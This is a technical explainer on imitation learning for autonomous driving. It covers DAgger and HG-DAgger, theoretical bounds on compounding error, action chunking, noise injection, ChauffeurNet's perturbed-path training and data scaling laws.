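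In this argument, $\varepsilon$ must be the error in states that the policy itself reaches, which we can get from DAgger's rounds but not from expert recordings. DAgger's $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single policy could achieve over the states visited in all the rounds. The proof relies on results about *no-regret* learning, in which a program commits to a policy before each round and its average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy chosen in hindsight. Retraining on everything collected so far has this property for some losses, including the penalised least squares used for the kart controller. The proof doesn't cover deep neural networks, although Bagnell reports that DAgger often works well outside the conditions of the proof.

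The error $\varepsilon_N$ may not be small, because the collection now includes strange positions as well as ordinary driving, and a small network may be unable to fit both. According to Bagnell, either the growing collection becomes too hard to fit with a small error, or one of the policies drives nearly as well as the expert.

The size of $u$ depends on the road. Suppose again that $T = 300$ and the error is 0.001, and that a step costs 1 when the car is out of its lane. On a dry, straight road with wide shoulders, an expert who takes over after a bad steering angle might return to the lane within a second. If so, $u$ is 5, and the extra cost is guaranteed to be at most $5 \times 300 \times 0.001 = 1.5$ steps, plus the constant.

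On an icy bend, one wrong movement of the wheel starts a slide into the ditch that neither the policy nor the expert can stop. If the bend comes early in the drive, nearly all 300 steps are lost, so $u$ is close to 300 and the guarantee is about $300 \times 300 \times 0.001 = 90$. This is $T^2\varepsilon$, no better than behaviour cloning. Because $u$ covers the worst state the policy can reach, one such bend is enough to make the guarantee this weak, though the car may still do well if the policy nearly always takes the bend correctly.

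The expert's labels are no help once the slide has begun, because by then no steering angle is right.

A cliff edge adds another difficulty, because the expert may be able to drive closer to it than the learner can. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies this problem for a related family of methods, which search for better behaviour around a chosen set of states. It proves that including states reached by good policies within the learner's ability helps. For the cliff road, that would mean practising on a line further from the edge as well as on the expert's line.

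The kart can fall off Star Track at any point, but it loses only a moment because the game puts it back. That keeps $u$ small and makes the game a favourable test for DAgger.

### A real car on a dirt oval

In *Agile Autonomous Driving using End-to-End Deep Imitation Learning*, Pan, Cheng and colleagues ran a harder test, comparing behaviour cloning with DAgger on AutoRally, a one-fifth-scale off-road car about a metre long and weighing 22 kilograms. It ran on an oval dirt track about 3 metres wide and 30 metres long, with a target speed of 7.5 metres per second. The policy chose steering and throttle 50 times a second, so a one-minute run had $T = 3{,}000$.

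The expert was a program that repeatedly planned the next two seconds of driving, using satellite positioning and motion sensors worth more than $6,000. The learner was a network with about 10 million parameters that received only a camera image and wheel speeds, from sensors worth less than $500. Pan and colleagues preferred a program to a person partly because their version of the guarantee requires an expert that stays stable from any starting point and after any disturbance. This is the same idea as a small $u$.

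They ran three rounds of DAgger, with the expert making 60, 36 and then 21 percent of the decisions during data collection. The behaviour-cloned networks got the same number of examples, all from the expert's own driving. The results below are averages over three runs per network. For comparison, the expert averaged 6.05 metres per second.

| Training examples | Behaviour cloning: share of the minute completed | Behaviour cloning: average speed | DAgger: share of the minute completed | DAgger: average speed |
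|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 100% | 4.97 m/s | – | – |
| 6,000 | 51% | 6.02 m/s | 100% | 6.02 m/s |
| 9,000 | 53% | 5.79 m/s | 100% | 5.89 m/s |
| 12,000 | 69% | 5.95 m/s | 100% | 6.07 m/s |

At full speed, the behaviour-cloned networks crashed and the DAgger networks did not. In the crash that Pan and colleagues illustrate, the car hit the boundary in a part of the track that the expert's demonstrations rarely covered.

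The network in the first row, trained on the least data, completed every run because it had learned the steering better than the throttle and drove about a fifth slower than the expert. More data improved the throttle, and the faster cars crashed. DAgger started from the slow network, which could already complete the track, and made it faster without making it crash. Three runs per network on a single oval is a small sample, but the difference is large and appears at every dataset size.

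### When the expert is a person

DAgger requires a half-trained policy to drive and make mistakes, which is harmless in a video game. The AutoRally team laid soft plastic tubes around their track, kept a remote stop button ready, and threw out the data from runs that were about to end in a crash. On a public road, an early DAgger policy would endanger everyone nearby.

The other practical problem is that people make poor labellers when they aren't driving. In pure DAgger, the expert turns a wheel that doesn't control the car. If the car drifts right and the expert steers two degrees left, the car keeps drifting because the policy is in control. The expert then turns further, to five degrees and then ten, and the dataset ends up with ten degrees left as the correct response to a mild drift.

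Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, explain that people need to feel a system respond in order to control it well. Giving the expert control at random moments doesn't solve this, because the car then obeys the wheel only some of the time. This can feel to the driver like a delay in the steering. Kelly and colleagues compare the result to the oscillations a pilot can cause by overcorrecting an aircraft.

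Pan and colleagues note that people who label recorded images afterwards can't see motion in a still picture, though an off-road driver depends on it. They conclude that DAgger with human teachers can perform as badly as behaviour cloning. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) points out that people also act partly from memory, so the same person may label the same state differently on two occasions.

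HG-DAgger (Human-Gated DAgger) deals with both problems by letting the human expert take over. The policy drives until the expert judges that it has entered an unsafe state. The expert then takes full control, steers back to safety, and returns control to the policy. Only the expert's actions during these takeovers enter the dataset. The labels therefore come from someone who is actually driving, and the expert can stop most mistakes before they become accidents.

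Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and further behaviour cloning on a two-lane, one-way road. A stationary car blocked one lane or the other roughly every 30 metres, so the policy had to weave between them. The policy received its own position, heading and speed and the distances to the lane edges and the nearest obstacles. All three methods started from the same behaviour-cloned policy, trained on 10,000 human labels, and received up to 2,000 more labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger reduced collisions and road departures faster and more steadily than the other two methods.

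DAgger's results became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy had more control. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the perceived delay had begun to spoil the human labels, though they did not test this separately. They also report that their own method drove better than either rival method on a full-size car, an MG GS, on a road with simulated obstacles and a safety driver on board.

The takeovers also provide a warning signal. The policy in HG-DAgger is a group of networks, whose outputs tend to differ more in unfamiliar states. The software records how much they differ each time the human steps in, and averages the last quarter of those values to set a threshold. When the networks differ by more than this threshold, the policy is probably in a state it can't handle well.

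Human takeovers also have drawbacks. The expert steps in after the mistake, so the data shows how to recover but has no label for what the policy should have done a second earlier. DAgger's guarantee doesn't carry over directly, because HG-DAgger keeps no labels for the stretches in which the policy was driving. The method also needs a person who can spot danger and react in time, and Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out some uses.

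Another problem is that a cautious expert takes over so early that the dataset contains few recoveries from serious errors. Ahn, Kim and Park (2022), in *Vision-based Autonomous Driving for Unstructured Environments Using Imitation Learning*, therefore let software decide when to switch. They trained a full-size Hyundai to drive through parking lots. Instead of steering, the expert used a mouse to click on the point in the camera image where the car should go next, and pure pursuit, the rule that Pomerleau had used, turned that point into a steering angle. A person can choose such a point without knowing the current steering angle, whereas drivers normally think in terms of turning a little more or a little less.

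The network chose its own point at the same time. When the two points were too far apart, or the network was too uncertain, the car followed the expert's point and the software saved the example. The first policy learned from 6,425 examples, and the next five rounds added 9,845 more. During those rounds, the network's share of control rose from 44 to 90 percent. The policy needed less correction as the data grew, though its share of control measures agreement with the expert, not safety.

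The conditions suited a human teacher because the obstacles stood still, the route had no junctions, and the car went no faster than 2.2 metres per second, which left time to aim a mouse. At road speeds, developers have more often used programs as teachers, including for openpilot, since a program can label every state in a simulated drive and doesn't need feedback from the car's response.

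## Must the errors grow? Theorems for discrete and continuous actions

DAgger and its variants need an expert who stays available after the first policy has begun to drive. That is expensive, and the usual justification for the expense is the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound. However, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that behaviour cloning can avoid quadratic growth with no further help from the expert. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially when actions are continuous, as steering angles are. The results rest on different assumptions, so both can be true, and a car meets some of the conditions for each.

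### Scoring the whole drive

The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound came from multiplying the probability of a disagreement somewhere in a drive, at most $T\varepsilon$, by the largest drop in performance a disagreement can cause, $T$. Foster and colleagues estimate the probability of a disagreement, $p$, directly instead of deriving it from $\varepsilon$. The two drives are identical until the first disagreement, so $p$ is the same whether the expert or the policy is in control, and covariate shift does no harm at this point in the argument.

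A simplified version of their reasoning shows how many demonstrations it takes to make $p$ small. Suppose training picks from a million candidate policies, one of which is the expert's own, and settles on a candidate that matches the expert at every step of 1,000 recorded drives. A candidate that disagrees with the expert somewhere in a share $p$ of all drives gets through the recordings undetected with probability $(1-p)^{1000}$. The chance that any such candidate gets through is at most

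$$10^6 (1-p)^{1000} \le 10^6 e^{-1000p},$$

which falls to 1 percent when $p$ is about 0.018. With 99 percent confidence, then, the chosen policy agrees with the expert from start to finish in about 98 percent of drives. The length of a drive appears nowhere in this calculation.

If a drive has 300 steps that cost up to 1 each, the expected extra cost is at most $0.018 \times 300$, or about 5.5 steps. The older analysis used the same recordings to bound $\varepsilon$ at about 0.018, then multiplied by $T^2$, which gives roughly 1,660 steps, more than the whole drive contains. The two halves of the older argument assume different worst cases. The per-step error can be as large as $p$ only if the policy is wrong at every step of the drives it gets wrong. Such a policy gets a share $\varepsilon$ of drives wrong, but the $T^2$ factor allows for a share $T\varepsilon$. The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound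 still holds for any given $\varepsilon$, and the new result concerns how quickly demonstrations reduce the error.

Real training seldom matches every recorded action, so Foster and colleagues prove their main result for the *logarithmic loss*, the negative-logarithm loss from the first section, summed here over every step of every demonstration:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{1}{\pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}$$

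$\Pi$ is the *policy class*, the set of policies that training can choose from. There are $n$ demonstrations, and $\pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action at step $t$ of demonstration $i$. The loss summed over one drive is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy picks the expert's action at every step. A policy that gives the expert's action a probability of 0.999 at each of 300 steps gives the whole sequence a probability of 0.74. The loss therefore scores complete drives, although the program computes it one step at a time.

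For an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, the guarantee is

$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi_E) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. $R$ is the largest total cost that a drive can have, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. Neural networks don't form a finite list, but similar guarantees hold with other measures of how complex the class is.

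The guarantee requires the class to contain the expert's policy, a condition called *realizability*. It also requires the same policy to be used at every time step. If each step has its own policy, chosen separately from a million candidates, the logarithm of the number of combinations grows in proportion to $T$. With a cost of up to 1 per step, the bound then grows quadratically again. Forward training also uses a separate policy for each step.

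The bound can still depend on the horizon $T$ through $R$. If each drive gets a single mark, 1 for failure and 0 for success, then $R = 1$ and the bound doesn't depend on $T$. The total reward is then said to be normalised. If every step out of the lane adds a penalty of 1, then $R = T$ and the bound grows in proportion to the length of the drive.

Experts who vary their choices at random are harder to copy. Foster and colleagues prove that when each of $T$ steps can add 1 to the total loss, a learner may need a number of demonstrations proportional to $T^2$ to reach a fixed level of performance. The number needed is only proportional to $T$ if no single action changes the expected result by more than a fixed amount.

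### What an expert on call can add

Consulting the expert during training doesn't improve these guarantees in general. Suppose that one drive in 1,000 takes place in snow, that two candidate policies differ only in snow, and that the learner has 1,000 drives to learn from. There is a 37 percent chance that none of those drives takes place in snow. The expert can't label a situation that doesn't come up, so DAgger then has to guess between the candidates, just as behaviour cloning does. Foster and colleagues' proof uses a problem with two states, two actions and two policies, in which a single mistake never sets the learner back by more than one step. Even there, any learner can fall short of the expert by an amount proportional to $T/n$.

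This rules out a method that is better for every policy class, but DAgger can still be better for particular ones. It helps when each step has its own policy, and in a two-step problem that Foster and colleagues constructed. In that problem, the expert's first action follows a complicated rule, but a wrong first action is simple to correct at the second step. Behaviour cloning has to learn the complicated rule, whereas DAgger can get the first action wrong and learn the correction. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, but they expect online experts to help in practice, for reasons that the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to capture.

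Their experiments varied the length of a task while keeping its difficulty about the same. In Walker2d, a simulated stick figure walks by moving its joints, and in BeamRider, an old Atari game, the player shoots down enemies. The expert in each case was a network trained by reinforcement learning. The imitator had the same structure but started from new random weights, so some setting of its weights would reproduce the expert. Rewards were scaled so that the expert's average total stayed at 1. As the task grew from 50 to 500 steps, the imitator's shortfall in reward barely changed in Walker2d and shrank slightly in BeamRider, perhaps because longer games contain more examples.

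The results were less clear in a toy driving task, where a car moved forward one row at a time on a grid and could change lanes to avoid obstacles and reach a goal. The shortfall rose slightly with the horizon. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer courses needing a somewhat more complex policy, and the weights of their expert networks did grow with course length.

### One millimetre at a time

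For continuous actions such as steering angles, it makes more sense to ask how large an error is and what happens to it afterwards. Consider a car's sideways distance from the line that the expert would have driven:

$$x_{t+1} = \rho\, x_t + \delta$$

At each decision, the policy adds a new error $\delta$, and the existing offset is multiplied by $\rho$. Suppose the car starts on the line and $\delta$ is 1 millimetre. After 100 decisions, or ten seconds at ten decisions a second, the offset is

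$$x_{100} = \delta\,\frac{1-\rho^{100}}{1-\rho} \quad \text{for } \rho \ne 1.$$

With $\rho = 0.95$, the offset is about 2 centimetres and never gets larger, however long the drive lasts. With $\rho = 1$, the errors add up to 10 centimetres. With $\rho = 1.05$, the offset is 2.6 metres, and the car from the country-road example, which has 85 centimetres to spare, reaches the line after 78 decisions. The policy makes the same 1-millimetre error on the expert's path in all three cases, so an open-loop test on the expert's recordings could not distinguish them.

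The value of $\rho$ depends partly on the learned policy. Suppose an offset stays the same unless the policy steers. Then $\rho = 0.95$ if the policy removes 5 percent of the offset at each decision, $\rho = 1$ if it doesn't respond to the offset, and $\rho = 1.05$ if it steers slightly the wrong way and adds 5 percent. Recordings of an expert who never leaves the line show the right steering at $x = 0$ but not how the steering should change as the car moves away from the line, so policies with any of these three values could fit the training data.

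Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues (2024), in *Stable-BC*, write the same idea for vehicles and robots with many state variables. Close to the demonstrations, the matrix

$$\nabla_x f + \nabla_u f \, \nabla_x \pi$$

determines how an error in the robot's own state develops. Here $f$ describes how the robot moves, $x$ is its state and $u$ is its action. The first term is what the error would do if the policy ignored it. The second combines the effect of an action on the motion with the change in the policy's action as the state changes, and this is the part that training can alter. Mehta and colleagues work in continuous time, where errors shrink if all the eigenvalues of the matrix (numbers that play the role of $\rho$) have negative real parts. Their method adds a penalty to the ordinary behaviour cloning loss whenever an eigenvalue has a positive real part.

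The penalty requires only a model of how the robot moves, not an expert on call. Mehta and colleagues report that their method beat the methods they compared it with, in simulation and on a robot arm playing simplified air hockey. If there is no model of the surroundings, the method also penalises the policy for reacting strongly to them. That is awkward for driving, since a car has to react strongly when another car pulls out.

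### Two systems that the data cannot tell apart

Simchowitz and colleagues show that a learner's small errors need not die out, even if the system is stable by itself. They consider systems in which the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially, both when nobody acts and when the expert is in control. Their proof centers on two such systems in which the expert's demonstrations are identical.

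With one choice of their constants, the systems work as follows. The state consists of two numbers, $x$ and $y$. Left alone, system A changes according to

$$x' = 1.25x + 0.375y, \qquad y' = -0.375x + 0.5y,$$

and system B according to

$$x' = -0.9375x + 0.375y, \qquad y' = 0.5y,$$

where the primes mark the values at the next step. An action adds a chosen amount to each new value. In system A, $x$ would grow by 25 percent a step if it were on its own, but any growth in $x$ pushes $y$ down, and $y$ then pulls $x$ back. This link keeps the system stable.

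The relevant demonstrations start at $x = 0$. In both systems, the expert cancels the effect of $y$ on $x$ by adding $-0.375y$, so $x$ stays at zero and $y$ halves at every step. The recordings from the two systems are therefore identical. A learner can copy this response to $y$ perfectly, but the recordings contain no examples of how to respond when $x$ is not zero.

Suppose the learner responds to $x$ by adding $ax$. Because it also copies the expert's response to $y$, it removes the link that kept system A stable. Each step then multiplies $x$ by $1.25 + a$ in system A and by $-0.9375 + a$ in system B. These factors differ by 2.1875, so for any value of $a$, at least one has an absolute value of 1.09 or more. Even the best choice of $a$ makes $x$ grow in magnitude by about 9 percent a step in both systems, so after 100 steps an error is nearly 8,000 times its original size.

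In the full construction, about half of the demonstrations start in another region, where the expert's action follows an irregular curve. The learner has only a finite number of examples, so it makes a small error on this curve, which pushes $x$ away from zero at the next step. The expert never makes this error, so its demonstrations don't show how to correct it.

For at least one system in the theorem's family, the error during driving is at least a constant times $1.05^T$ times the error attainable on the expert's own states, up to a ceiling. For $T = 100$, $1.05^T$ is about 130. The theorem covers every method that learns only from demonstrations, including reinforcement learning on recorded data with the cost known, provided the learned policy is smooth, reacts only to the current state, and contains no randomness that depends on that state. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a stronger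 result for systems that are unstable when left alone, such as a car reversing with a trailer. In the worst case, the error in such a system at least doubles at every step until it reaches a ceiling, for every kind of policy.

They also trained networks on a four-dimensional version of the stable system, using 8,192 demonstrations. As training went on, the networks' loss on held-out demonstrations fell while their closed-loop error rose. Sending no control or random control gave larger errors at first, but those errors did not build up, and over the longer runs both had smaller errors than every learned policy. The score measured only how far the system strayed in the vulnerable direction, so a policy could score well without doing the expert's job.

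### Why both results hold

Foster and colleagues' guarantee requires $p$, the chance of any disagreement in a drive, to be small. It can be small when the actions are "left", "straight" and "right", but if the expert steers 2 degrees and the network outputs 2.001, they disagree. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that even for simple curves and perfect examples, the average size of the error can shrink in proportion to $1/n$ while the probability of an inexact answer stays at 1. Then $p = 1$, and the guarantee is useless. Rounding steering angles to a short list makes exact agreement possible, but the rounding error becomes a new $\delta$, which can grow like any other.

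Realizability does not explain why the two results differ, because the policy class contains the expert in both. In the exponential example, training could choose the expert's policy if the data identified it. When the class doesn't contain the expert, some per-step error $\varepsilon$ remains however much data there is, and Foster and colleagues show that the extra cost can again be as large as $RT\varepsilon$. If each step can cost up to 1, then $R = T$ and this becomes $T^2\varepsilon$.

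Walker2d is a useful check on both theories because its actions are continuous, yet its errors did not grow with the horizon. This shows that exponential growth, though possible with continuous actions, is not inevitable. Squared error also did about as well as logarithmic loss on Walker2d and the toy driving task, so switching the loss would probably not make a bad driver good.

### Which conditions a car meets

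A driving network normally uses the same weights at every step, so it meets the sharing condition. Whether the total cost stays fixed as drives get longer depends on how its developers define the cost. Realizability is much harder to defend, because a person remembers a cyclist who disappeared behind a hedge, while a network that receives a single camera image has no record of the cyclist. People are also inconsistent, so human demonstrations fall in the harder case, where the amount of data needed can grow with $T^2$.

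Steering is continuous, so the exponential result is a concern for driving too, but a car differs from the two systems in the proof. It is less stable than that pair, because a drifting car keeps drifting if the wheel is held still. But the proof assumes that the learner has no information about which of the two systems it is controlling. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that a learner given the dynamics could be restricted to policies that stabilise them. Engineers know that steering left moves a car left. Pomerleau's computed labels and the penalty in Stable-BC use this kind of knowledge, but plain behaviour cloning does not. Assuming no such knowledge is more plausible for tyre grip on ice or the reactions of other drivers.

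The controller in the Star Track experiment met the sharing condition but few of the others. Its steering was continuous and its expert was a person. Extra laps never brought behaviour cloning up to DAgger's level, which suggests that no weighted sum of pixels could reproduce that person's steering everywhere. The falls are therefore not evidence against Foster and colleagues' theorem. The AutoRally network was far more flexible, but it had poorer sensors than its expert, so it too may have been unable to match the expert.

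### Committing to several actions at once

Several remedies need no expert on call. One is *action chunking*, in which the policy reads the state once, predicts a sequence of actions, and carries out several of them before it reads the state again. Simchowitz and colleagues found that executing chunks of four or eight actions in their difficult system greatly reduced the growth of errors. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) later proved, in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, that if the system is stable when left alone and the chunks are long enough, the error over a whole drive is at most the error on the expert's states times a constant that does not depend on $T$.

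Chunking helps because the harm comes from the policy's reactions to its own errors. While a chunk is running, the policy isn't reacting, and the system's natural stability shrinks any deviation. Suppose the deviation shrinks by 5 percent a step during a chunk, and each new reading of the state can multiply it by up to three. A chunk of 22 actions is then long enough for the deviation to shrink overall, since $3 \times 0.95^{22}$ is just under 1. If each reading could multiply the deviation by nine, 43 actions would be enough. The required length grows only with the logarithm of this multiplier.

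The theorem's guarantee holds only if the policy carries out the chunk it predicts, so it doesn't cover a policy that predicts 20 actions, performs one and then predicts again. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern on a difficult simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool. Success rose sharply when the arm executed slightly longer chunks, while the number of actions it predicted mattered much less.

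The stability requirement is hard for a car to meet. Zhang and colleagues argue that robot arms often meet it because the policy sends target positions to a fast low-level controller, which pulls the arm to each target wherever it started. A car that followed positions fixed on a map would behave similarly. But if the policy plans a path relative to the car's current position, a car that is half a metre too far right will stay half a metre too far right, even if its controller follows the path perfectly. Long chunks are also dangerous in traffic. A chunk of 22 decisions at ten a second lasts 2.2 seconds, during which a car at 20 metres per second covers 44 metres without responding to anything new.

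### Policies that choose at random

A *diffusion policy* starts from random numbers and refines them over several steps into an action or a chunk of actions. Researchers usually recommend these policies because they can represent several valid actions in the same state. Simchowitz and colleagues found a benefit even when the expert always took the same action in a given state. In their difficult system, a diffusion policy built up less error than an ordinary network, and adding chunks improved it further.

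They give a simplified explanation. Suppose an offset grows by 5 percent a step and may or may not switch sides, and the policy doesn't know which. At each step, the policy picks one of the two possibilities at random and applies the exact correction for it. Half the time, the car returns exactly to the line and stays there. Otherwise the correction goes the wrong way and the offset grows to 2.1 times its size. After ten steps, only one drive in 1,024 is still off the line, though in that drive a 1-millimetre error has become 1.7 metres. The average offset still grows exponentially, but the cost of a drive is capped, so the average cost stays much lower than it would for a smooth, predictable policy.

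This strategy was built by hand for a one-dimensional problem, and it doesn't show that trained diffusion policies do anything similar. Simchowitz and colleagues call their evidence for complex policies very preliminary. They also prove that, for a broad class of smooth policies whose randomness may depend on the state, errors in the same systems still either grow exponentially or shrink more slowly with extra data than they do on the expert's own states. So the benefit of diffusion policies against compounding error has been observed and has a plausible mechanism, while the benefit of action chunking has been proved for stable systems.

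### Noise in the demonstrations

The remaining remedy is to add small random disturbances to the steering while the expert drives, and to record the steering the expert intended. The expert has to correct the disturbances, so the recordings show how to recover. Suppose the expert removes 5 percent of any offset at each decision, and the disturbances have a standard deviation of 10 millimetres. The car's position then spreads around the line with a standard deviation of about 32 millimetres. The recordings therefore include many examples of the response that sets $\rho$, which would be missing if the expert stayed exactly on the line.

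Simchowitz and colleagues had proved that the bound on behaviour cloning's error grows only in proportion to $T$, rather than exponentially, if the expert keeps the system stable and the expert's states are spread smoothly enough in every direction. Zhang and colleagues show that noise doesn't have to reach every direction. Noise added to the steering pushes the car in the same directions as a policy's mistakes, because those also enter through the steering. Zhang and colleagues prove that mixing one round of noisy demonstrations with clean ones prevents exponential growth, even if the system is unstable when left alone. The expert must keep it stable, and both the expert's policy and the system must respond smoothly to small changes.

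The clean recordings are necessary because noise can shift the average path away from the expert's normal path. If all the recordings are noisy, even a policy that fits them perfectly can have an error that depends on the size of the noise. The labels must also be free of noise, or the network will have to fit random steering.

The best-known earlier method of this kind is DART, which Laskey and colleagues introduced in 2017. It adjusts the noise using measurements of the learned policy, so it needs repeated rounds of training and data collection. Zhang and colleagues argue that this adjustment is unnecessary. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal, plain noise that was strong enough did about as well as the methods that collect data in rounds. On Humanoid, a simulated human body, DAgger and DART sometimes did worse than plain noise, either because the learned policy produced poor trajectories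 to label or because DART shaped the noise too aggressively.

The bodies here were simulated, and the experts were programs. In a real car, the driver would feel the disturbances, and the software would have to separate the steering the driver intended from what the wheels did. The noise would also have to stay small, because a driver in traffic can tolerate a few centimetres of random movement but not the metre-wide displacements that ALVINN's software could safely create in its images.

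## ChauffeurNet and the scaling studies: how much of driving data can cover

Small disturbances to the steering add states within a few centimetres of the expert's path, but a car in traffic can be in far more situations. Dividing the car's lane offset, heading and speed into ten levels each gives 1,000 combinations. Doing the same for the position along the road, position across it, heading and speed of five other road users gives $10^{20}$ combinations. Multiplied together, these make $10^{23}$ states, before counting traffic lights or weather. Waymo trained its driving network ChauffeurNet in 2018 on about 30 million examples. Even if every example fell in a different state, they would cover only three states in every $10^{16}$.

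This count rules out a lookup table, which can only return actions for states it has stored, but not a network, which can give similar outputs for similar inputs. For example, if a cyclist far behind the car moves a metre to the left, the state changes but the correct steering angle doesn't.

In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of generalisation on real recordings, though only open-loop. They sorted the recordings into 23 types of situation and left two types out of training: passing an obstacle on a highway, and waiting to turn. With 50,000 demonstrations, the network's predicted paths were less accurate on the missing types than on similar types it had trained on. With 2 million, most of that difference disappeared, and the network did better on highway obstacles than on the comparable types.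 Zheng and colleagues suggest that it combined fast driving with passing obstacles at low speed, both of which were in the training data.

Behaviour cloning therefore depends on whether the data cover the states that the policy will reach, including rare and dangerous ones. Kieto describes this coverage as the method's fundamental limit. Recordings lack recoveries, which careful drivers seldom need to make, and very rare events, such as a mattress falling off a lorry. More driving will eventually capture such events but adds few recoveries. ChauffeurNet was largely an attempt to supply recoveries by other means.

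### A map in, a path out

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) gave their network an easier task than DAVE-2's. A separate perception system uses lasers and cameras to find the other road users, and software draws the result as a map seen from above. The network plans a path on this map, and a controller turns the path into steering and acceleration.

The map covers a square 80 metres across, at 20 centimetres per pixel, and extends 64 metres ahead of the car. Its layers show lanes, kerbs, stop signs, traffic lights, speed limits, the intended route and the car's outline. Boxes mark where vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians have been over the past second, and a trail of points marks the car's positions over the past eight seconds. The output is ten future points, 0.2 seconds apart, each with a position, heading and speed.

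The examples came from about 60 days' worth of continuous driving by expert drivers. Bansal and colleagues left out highways, where a car needs to see further than 64 metres.

The trail of past positions caused the same problem that Spencer and colleagues describe with previous actions. In the recordings, a car that is about to stop at a stop sign is usually slowing down already, so a network can predict the stop from the trail without using the sign. When such a network drives, it never starts to slow down, so it never stops. Bansal and colleagues therefore erased the trail from half of the training examples, which forced the network to use the rest of the map. They later tested the finished system in 20 simulated scenarios with the stop sign drawn on the map and 20 without it, and the car behaved correctly in all of them.

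Plain behaviour cloning still wasn't enough. On narrow streets, the car got stuck behind parked vehicles or hit them when it could have steered around them. Poor perception is an unlikely explanation, since the map showed the parked vehicle as a clearly drawn box.

### Perturbed paths and penalties

Bansal and colleagues created recovery examples by altering the expert's recorded paths. They kept the start and end of a path fixed, moved its midpoint by up to half a metre sideways and lengthwise, and turned the car's heading there by up to 60 degrees. Then they fitted a smooth curve through the three points and discarded any curve too sharp to drive. The network receives the map as seen from the displaced midpoint and is trained to output the second half of the curve, which leads back to the expert's path.

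Redrawing a map from half a metre to the left avoids the distortions in ALVINN's and DAVE-2's shifted images. The altered examples had a tenth of the weight of real ones in training so that the network would not learn to swerve.

Some of the altered paths run into other vehicles or off the road. Bansal and colleagues kept these paths on purpose, because they had added losses that penalise such outcomes directly. The collision loss for future point $k$ is

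$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{collision}} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x}\sum_{y} B_k(x,y)\,O_k(x,y)$$

$W$ and $H$ are the width and height of the map in pixels, both 400. $B_k(x,y)$ is the network's estimate of the probability that the car's body will cover pixel $(x,y)$, and $O_k(x,y)$ is 1 if another road user is there at that moment and 0 otherwise. Suppose the network predicts with certainty a path that overlaps a parked car in a strip 40 centimetres wide and 3 metres long. The strip covers 2 by 15 pixels, so the loss is 30/160,000. Training can reduce this loss by moving the predicted path sideways, regardless of what the expert did.

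Without the altered paths, this loss would soon have no effect. The recordings contain no collisions, so the network's predictions don't overlap with anything once they are close to the recorded paths. The altered paths keep producing overlaps throughout training. However, $O_k$ comes from the recording, so an oncoming van stays on its recorded course even if the altered path cuts in front of it. The loss is therefore more realistic for parked cars than for moving ones.

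A second loss penalises any part of the car that leaves the road in the same way. Bansal and colleagues also say that their added losses encourage progress, but none rewards distance covered. The closest is the geometry loss, which penalises any part of the car's predicted body that falls outside the target path, regardless of speed.

The added losses can conflict with imitation. If an altered path goes through a parked car, the imitation losses push the network towards a collision that the collision loss penalizes. Bansal and colleagues tried two solutions. One halves the weight of the imitation losses for every example. The other, *imitation dropout*, switches them off for a random half of the examples and leaves them at full weight for the rest.

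### Which changes helped

They compared five versions of the network in closed-loop simulation. All five handled stop signs, red lights and ordinary lane following well. Harder situations separated them, with 20 variations of each:

| Training | Parked car on a two-way street | Recovery when starting out of position before a bend |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, with the trail erased from half the examples | Collided about half the time, sometimes got stuck | Never recovered |
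| The same, plus altered paths | Collided about half the time | Recovered in half |
| The same, plus altered paths and added losses | Collided about half the time | Recovered in half |
| All of these, with imitation losses at half weight | Collided about half the time | Always recovered |
| All of these, with imitation dropout instead | Collided in 10 percent | Always recovered |

The recovery results are the clearest. Adding only the altered paths, which needed no new expert labels, took the network from never recovering to recovering in half of the variations, those with lower starting speeds.

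Getting around the parked car required every ingredient. The last two versions give imitation the same average weight, but only dropout helped here. Perhaps at half weight the imitation losses still oppose the collision loss on every example, whereas dropout removes that conflict from half of them, but Bansal and colleagues did not test this. They also note that some variations of the scenario gave the car too little time to get around, so even a perfect driver might not have avoided every collision.

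In the third situation, a slower car was ahead in the lane. Some versions braked to a stop and stayed there, and at the largest speed difference most versions hit the other car. Halving the imitation weight worked better than dropout in the hardest cases. The dropout version twice grazed the left edge of the road while trying to pass too aggressively. Each situation had only 20 variations, so small differences between versions mean little, but the changes in the table are large.

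Plain behaviour cloning predicted the expert's path more accurately than the dropout version on 10,000 ordinary recorded examples, but it drove far worse.

Waymo also put the dropout version in a real car, where it handled turns, stop signs and traffic lights. Bansal and colleagues judged it not yet fully competitive with conventional planning software.

### Does more data close the gap?

ChauffeurNet's examples amounted to about 1,440 hours of driving. Later studies used far more, and several fitted a *scaling law*, a formula for how error falls as the amount of data grows. A common form is

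$$E(x) = \beta x^{-c} + E_\infty$$

where $x$ is the amount of data, $\beta$ is a constant, $c$ sets how quickly the error falls, and $E_\infty$ is a floor that no amount of data removes.

Zheng and colleagues, working partly at the carmaker Li Auto, trained models on sets of 10,000 to 4 million demonstrations, the largest about 30,000 hours long. The open-loop error of the predicted paths fitted a power law with $c = 0.188$ and no floor. By this formula, doubling the data cuts the error by 12 percent, and halving the error takes about 40 times as much data.

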